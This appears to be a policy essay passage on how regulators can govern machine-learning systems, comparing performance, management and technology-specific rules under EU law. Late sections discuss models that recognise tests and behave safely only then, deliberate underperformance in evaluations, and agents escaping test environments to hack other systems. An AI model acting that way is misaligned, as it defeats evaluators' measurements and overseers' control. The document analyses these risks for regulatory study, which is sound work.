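New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code under its Building Act of 1991. Walls had to keep out moisture adequately, and builders could choose how. Many chose flat, plastered cladding with no drainage gap behind it, and from the later 1990s many built the frames from untreated timber. Water got in around windows and joints, could not get out, and rotted the frames. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

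*Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin et al., 2019) cites the political scientist Peter May for the argument that performance standards avoid favouring particular producers. May's 2003 study of the leaky buildings treated them as a failure of accountability in the whole regulatory system. The code relied on councils and private certifiers to judge whether unfamiliar designs would work, and they approved many that failed.

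Again the main cause was weak supervision. Builders have long known that wet timber rots, so a competent assessor could have listed the failure. But the case still shows the danger of slow feedback, because builders repeated the same mistake in thousands of homes before the damage became obvious, much as a driverless fleet repeats a flaw in its shared software.

### Volkswagen and the limits of performance standards

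A measurable target avoids some arguments about what a duty means, but firms can meet the target while defeating its purpose. Montgomery and colleagues divide a performance standard into a requirement, a criterion and a test. For a diesel car, the requirement is clean exhaust, the criterion is a limit on nitrogen oxides per mile, and the test is a fixed driving routine on rollers in a laboratory.

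In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that nearly half a million Volkswagen cars contained software that used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an emissions test, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. The cars passed, but on the road their emissions were up to 40 times the permitted amount. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

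Volkswagen gamed emissions tests with a kind of software that American law already banned, so regulators had listed this failure in advance. Engineers had to write that software, so investigators could look for the code that recognised the test. A network trained to pass a known test may come to rely on features found only in that test, even though nobody intended it and no line of code shows it. Testing in conditions that the maker did not choose can expose both deliberate cheating and this unintended reliance.

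Coglianese has long warned that performance standards can disappoint. In a 2017 passage that Montgomery and colleagues quote, he describes how the EPA tried to let manufacturers decide how to reduce nitrogen oxides from engines. To make this work, it added "layer upon layer of requirements" about testing, until manufacturers needed teams of engineers just to comply. Manufacturers could choose their own designs but had to follow very prescriptive rules for proving that those designs worked.

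Coglianese applies the argument to machine learning in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. A performance standard works only if the regulator can state the desired outcome clearly and monitor it. Standards bodies have called for algorithms to be "fair", "safe" and "explainable", but these words are too general to test against.

Coglianese and Crum make an exception for AI-assisted brakes, which have an outcome that is easy to state and measure. An inspector could similarly test whether a press stops for a dummy hand. Coglianese and Crum think such tests will be much harder to devise for general-purpose models, because people use these models for many different things.

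### Does management-based regulation reduce harm?

Outside these narrow uses, Coglianese and Crum would require firms to manage the risk themselves. A firm would have to identify possible failures, plan how to control them, test its system, keep records and revise the plan as it learned more. Auditors could check the plan, and the regulator might have to approve the plan of a firm with a bad record. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of Uber's plan might have led to more night-time testing and averted the crash in Tempe.

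Their approach still relies on a list of failures. The firm is to carry out a "thorough identification of possible AI failures and harms" and is expected to keep adding to the list. This is reasonable for failures that engineers can find by looking. For other failures, a plan can only provide precautions that work whatever the cause and a quick response once something has gone wrong.

Some evidence indicates that such rules reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2007 study by Lori Bennear, which found reductions in toxic air pollution in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it. They also cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett, which found that foodborne illness fell after the introduction of food-safety planning rules for juice. Both studies cover fields that suit planning rules because the hazards are familiar. A factory can measure the chemicals it releases, and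 a juice maker knows which bacteria are dangerous and that heating kills them. A firm with a learned component often has to discover what the hazards are. Even in established fields, The Regulatory Review article calls the evidence for long-term benefits "less clear", because firms' efforts can fade.

Critics say that management-based rules reward paperwork. Coglianese and Crum accept that without continuing oversight, firms may only "go through the motions". The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was a serious example of this. The FSA's supervision of Northern Rock was another, since the regulator had a reasonable procedure but did not follow it. If a regulator can mistake its own procedure for supervision, an inspector can easily make the same mistake about a supplier's plan.

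The FSA found a partial answer in its work on fair treatment. Firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that they had sold suitable products. According to Black, the FSA objected that customers could be satisfied with an unsuitable product because they could not judge it for themselves. It required firms to use mystery shoppers to check their own sales staff. An inspector should likewise give little weight to workers' confidence in a hand detector, and could ask for unannounced trials with a dummy hand. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 trials without a miss to show that the detector misses no more than one hand in 100. But even a few trials can reveal whether the firm's records match what its machine does.

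### When the firm knows more than the inspector

An inspector needs the supplier's training data, test results and recordings of failures. Ford reports that the FSA did not collect, or could not get, the information it needed to judge Northern Rock's risks, and argues that a regulator without direct information cedes control to the firms. For a learned component, the records should include rejected versions and failed tests, because a firm will naturally present the test it passed. Inspectors under the 1974 Act can already demand documents, but that power achieves little if nobody kept them. This is a good reason to combine a general duty with management rules that require record-keeping.

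Records are of little use to inspectors who cannot interpret them. After Northern Rock, the FSA planned to hire specialists who could challenge banks' risk models. A commentator quoted by Ford said the FSA would be pursuing "the same PhD rocket scientists the banks are chasing". A safety regulator hiring machine-learning engineers has to compete with AI companies in the same way. It can hire outside experts for a single case, but experts who usually work for the industry may share the industry's assumptions. Ford thinks "groupthink" among regulators and banks contributed to the financial crisis, and recommends more diverse and independent regulators.

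If a regulator seldom detects breaches, it also needs larger penalties to deter them. Citigroup's traders made £9.96 million, and the bank paid £13.96 million in all. Ignoring damage to its reputation, a bank that put the chance of detection at *p* would expect to lose money on such a scheme only if:

*p* × 13.96 > 9.96, or *p* > 71 per cent

Few regulators could promise to detect that many breaches of an unforeseen kind. In 2010 the FSA announced that it would base fines on up to 20 per cent of a firm's revenue from the business concerned, and it began to pursue senior individuals as well as companies. But heavy penalties can discourage a firm from looking for failures it would have to report. Regulators can reduce this problem by punishing concealment more heavily than honest error. NHTSA did something similar when it penalised Cruise for its incomplete reports rather than for the crash.

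The inspector still cannot see why the network fails, so the burden of proof matters. The FSA had to prove fault, whereas under the 1974 Act the employer must show that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The Act's approach suits learned components well, because the firm chose to use the network and can get the data and run the tests more easily than the inspector can.

The burden is fair only if the firm can meet it. No supplier can prove that its detector will never miss a hand, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. A firm can show what it tested, what it found and why it rejected other precautions, which is roughly what the Act already requires after an accident. But before an accident, the inspector has to identify the risk first. To get the firm's evidence before anyone is hurt, a regulator needs a rule that makes permission to use the machine depend on that evidence,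 as vehicle approval does for cars.

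## Rules written specifically for learned systems

### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers to get an outside body's approval before they can sell certain learned safety devices in the EU. The regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Most of it sets goals, much as the 1974 Act does. A manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, then eliminate the hazards or, if that is impossible, minimise the risks. Errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, whether a programmer wrote the logic or the system learned it in training.

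Manufacturers of most machines can certify their own products. The European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that always need third-party assessment. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components and built-in safety systems, both with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

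For the power press, this clearly departs from technology neutrality. A light curtain is on a second, less strict list, which includes devices that detect people. Its maker can certify it without an outside body by following a harmonised standard, a European standard that the European Commission has recognised as a way of meeting the law. A camera with a neural network does the same job, but if it counts as self-evolving, its maker needs outside assessment whatever standard the maker follows.

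The directive listed risky products by their intended use. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, the European Union added self-evolving safety systems because their "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" could make harm more likely and more severe whatever the use. To belong on the strict list, a category must present a serious inherent risk and meet one of four conditions, one of which is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new technologies. Engineers' inability to list failure modes with confidence is therefore a legal ground for outside assessment. If methods improve, the Commission can move the category to the less strict list without a new law.

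The regulation keeps its general goal for these systems and adds three requirements for self-evolving control systems:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The system must record data about its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

The recording duty requires evidence. The limit on movement adds a result to achieve, which an assessor can check without knowing why the network might go wrong. The limit protects people only partially, because a robot arm can injure someone without leaving its permitted space.

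An outside assessor cannot interpret the network's weights any better than the manufacturer can. The assessor's main advantage is that it has no product to sell, although the manufacturer pays the assessor's fee.

### Which systems are self-evolving?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Most learned safety devices stop learning before sale, so the provisions on self-evolving behaviour apply to them only if the term includes networks that no longer learn.

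Intertek (2025) argues that it does, on the grounds that the network's behaviour evolved during training and the risk comes from its having learned at all. Intertek sells testing and certification services, so a broad reading suits its business.

The text allows both readings. One recital excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen hand detector can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it to recognise hands, so it fits the first half of that description but arguably not the second. The stated reasons for the rule support Intertek's reading, because a frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that is still learning. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" supports the narrower reading, which would exempt nearly every hand detector now on sale.

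*Embodied AI* (2025) cites research by Tobias Mahler that treats the phrase as an attempt to future-proof the regulation. If the narrower reading prevails, the regulation will cover machines that keep changing but not the learned devices already in factories.

Official guidance could settle how authorities read the phrase, but it is late and will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group approved the first four chapters, which cover subjects such as vibration and seat belts, on 5 November 2026. In October the guide's editors had still not fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions.

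The requirement for outside assessment may also be too narrow, because it applies only to learned systems "ensuring safety functions". A robot arm might have one network that plans its movements and another that stops it when somebody comes near. Only the second would need outside assessment, even though a bad plan from the first could swing the arm into a worker. The general requirement that errors in the control logic cause no hazardous situation would still cover the planning network.

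The other definition covers changes after sale, because anyone who makes a "substantial modification" must have the machine assessed again. An unplanned change that increases a risk is substantial only if it requires new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. This definition suits machines whose dangers come from their moving parts and structure. Suppose a factory retrains its hand detector on its own photographs and the detector then misses more hands. If the only remedy needed is better training, the change may not count as a substantial modification.

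### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act covers a wider range of products and uses. Besides risk management, it imposes three main technical duties on the provider of a high-risk system:

- Data (Article 10): the training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose.
- Oversight (Article 14): people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.
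- Robustness (Article 15): the system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently throughout its life.

Article 15 sets a goal without a numerical threshold. Articles 10 and 14 require broad means regardless of the result. A provider whose system had never failed would still break Article 10 if its training data were unrepresentative. These duties therefore do more than specify what evidence is needed to show that a goal has been met.

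This is defensible where nobody can measure the result accurately enough. Aviation regulators also control training because they cannot test for one failure in a billion hours. But a provider can check whether data are complete only against conditions that somebody has thought of, so Article 10 still depends on a list of foreseen conditions. Human oversight is not a dependable substitute. The Uber test car in Tempe had a safety driver, and a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo taxi in Austin that a school bus was not loading.

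Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the harmonised standards that are meant to specify what words such as "appropriately" and "sufficiently" require. Ojanen objects that this lets industry-dominated bodies make political choices with little public oversight. The objection is stronger for decisions about how many missed people are acceptable than for technical matters such as how to calculate an error rate.

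*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that both of the Act's assessment procedures presuppose a test at one point in time, while the behaviour of systems that keep learning after release is meant to change. The Act exempts changes from reassessment if the provider specified them in advance. A provider could specify that a robot will adjust its grip within set limits, but could hardly specify everything a network might learn from a year of new images. A draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers some kinds of drift, but under a separate procedure with its own documents.

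### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because these standards and the national authorities were late.

| Duties | Previous date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | No change |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
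| AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

The last row also records a change of scope, because the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European workplace safety, explains that manufacturers should then need one conformity assessment instead of two. Until the Commission acts, which may take until August 2028, a learned hand detector will be subject to the Machinery Regulation's own rules but not to the AI Act's detailed duties on data.

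The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine which AI in products is high-risk. A component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a system meant solely for convenience, efficiency or automation does not have one. Such a system can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. The robot arm's planning network may therefore count as a safety component under the AI Act, even though the Machinery Regulation does not require an outside assessment.

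A transitional rule in the AI Act could discourage providers from correcting faults. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the Act's duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Retraining the system to correct a failure might end this exemption. Legislators wanted to spare existing products the cost of new certification, but leaving a learned system's design unchanged also leaves in place the faults found during its use.

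### General-purpose models

A company that runs driverless taxis can define where they may drive, as part of their "operational design domain", and then collect test miles there. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no such domain. Its developer does not know before release what people will ask it to do, so it has no defined set of uses to sample for testing.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare such a model to a Swiss army knife. They cite a study that found at least a hundred categories of use for large language models, the kind of model that produces text. By the rule of three, showing that dangerous answers make up no more than one in 1,000 in each category would take:

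100 × 3,000 = 300,000 answers, with no dangerous ones

A large developer could collect that many, though somebody would have to judge them all. The harder problem is that the harm also depends on the user. Coglianese and Crum point out that an experienced lawyer should notice when a model invents a court case, while a prisoner without a lawyer probably will not. A table of categories does not distinguish between these users, even though the same answer can be harmless to one and disastrous for the other.

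#### Why performance standards fit badly

Coglianese and Crum accept performance standards for a general-purpose model that does one well-defined job, such as checking legal citations. To show how such a standard fails, they describe a restaurant that uses a model to pass orders to the kitchen. A regulator could test how often the model gets an order wrong. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergies, a mistake could kill a customer, and the regulator's test would not have measured that risk.

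Coglianese and Crum think performance standards may often be as impractical as design rules, because regulators would have to identify every problem in advance and monitor compliance. They consider legal liability more flexible, because a regulator need not predict how a model will fail. But liability applies only after harm, and a court may struggle to decide whether the developer, the data supplier, the firm that adapted the model or the user should pay. They therefore prefer management-based regulation.

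Their argument is strong against a single standard for everything a model might do, but weaker against a standard for one serious outcome. The Omnibus added such a standard by banning AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system made for another purpose if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider can choose the safeguards, such as cleaning the training data or filtering the output, and an authority can test whether they work.

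Legislators added this ban two years after they passed the AI Act, and only after the tools had become widespread. The Robens committee complained about laws that grew this way, one contingency at a time.

#### The code of practice

The AI Act imposes broader duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to the public. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how a provider can do this. It names four risks that every such provider must consider:

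- the model helps somebody cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm;
- people lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model;
- the model makes cyberattacks easier or more damaging;
- the model manipulates people on a large scale.

The provider must also look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, drawing on what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios, tests the model and compares the results with acceptance criteria it defined itself. Its tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour.

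The four risks named in the code are effects with no stated cause, like the wrong outputs in a table for a pedestrian detector. That table is nearly complete because the detector has one task, but the code's list cannot be, so the code also requires a search for other risks. Nobody can say when that search is sufficient, and the provider conducting it has a commercial reason to stop.

The code leaves the legal goal in place and describes evidence that a provider has met it. Providers may rely on the code to show compliance, but the European Union states in the Omnibus that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the code therefore has weaker legal protection than one that follows a harmonised standard. This seems right while the methods are new, because a presumption of conformity would make it harder for the Commission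 to act on a risk the code does not cover.

#### When test results mislead

Both the code and the AI Act rely heavily on testing, and a test score can depend greatly on how the tester calculates it.

Suppose that a model answers 97 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors are independent, the chance that it is right five times in a row is:

0.97^5 ≈ 86 per cent

If a regulator required a score of 95 per cent, the model would pass or fail depending on which figure the regulator used. The consistent score is usually more relevant to safety, since a user who asks about an allergy needs every answer to be right. Neither score gives the failure rate in use unless the questions are a random sample of what people ask.

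A more serious problem arises if the model can detect that it is being tested. AI developers have reported signs of this in their own models.

Signs of recognition do not prove that a model behaves differently in tests, but if it does, the effect on the results can be large. Suppose that a model responds dangerously to one in every 100 relevant requests. Suppose too that it recognises nine out of ten test requests and always behaves safely when it does. The test will then measure a failure rate of:

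0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

That is one in 1,000, ten times better than the true rate. A longer test would only measure the wrong figure more precisely. Unlike Volkswagen's emissions software, this behaviour can arise without anyone intending it, and there is no separate piece of code to find.

Regulators can reduce the problem by making tests resemble real use as closely as possible, or by checking records of real use. Under the code, providers should guard against models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. But a provider can never be sure that a test is realistic enough, because the model may respond to a clue that no one has noticed.

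#### Agents that left their test environments

Testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to such tests. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test stops being exempt once the agent operates on other people's computers. The companies could reply that they never chose to test in the real world. The answer may also depend on whether they had already released the models involved.

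The code of practice had named both loss of control and cyberattacks as risks, but the Act's scope had not allowed for harm before the product went on sale. Product law usually starts at the sale because a machine still in the workshop can hurt only the people nearby. An agent connected to the internet can reach systems anywhere, even before it is sold.

A duty on activities avoids this gap. Section 3 of the 1974 Act covers how an employer conducts its business, including its tests. It protects people's health and safety, so it would apply if an escaped agent endangered patients by disabling a hospital's equipment, but not if the agent only copied a company's files.

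### Arguments for and against specific rules

With specific rules, firms know what to do and inspectors know what to check. A manufacturer may not know how much evidence it needs to show that it has minimised a risk, but it can easily find out whether its machine records the required data. Inspectors can also enforce a specific rule before anyone is hurt, which is much harder under the general duties of the 1974 Act.

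The main objection to rules written specifically for learned systems is that they go out of date. One reason is the Collingridge dilemma, which Ojanen describes. The effects of a technology are hard to predict until it is widespread, and by then it is hard to regulate. The AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures an input, so a developer with a more efficient training method could build a model below the threshold that is as dangerous as one above it. The Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it for the stricter duties. These powers keep the law current, but Ojanen warns that they also allow repeated changes without parliamentary debate.

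Broad definitions are an alternative, but they can be criticized for covering too much. Ojanen cites the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which invoked technology neutrality to object that the AI Act covered far more than machine learning that nobody can interpret. Ojanen replies that a narrower law would have had to distinguish between kinds of AI, so the objection is an argument for technology-specific regulation.

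Ojanen also observes that neutrality works mainly at a high level of abstraction, while applying a law usually requires attention to the specific technology. For example, the Machinery Regulation's requirement that control errors cause no hazardous situation applies to both a switch and a neural network, but showing compliance requires different evidence for each.

The consequences of a bad definition depend on what other law applies. If courts decide that a hand detector whose model is frozen is not self-evolving, its maker may avoid the strict assessment but must still minimise the risk of a crushed hand. If the AI Act's exemption covers the escaped agents, the Act has no broader duty to apply to the test instead.
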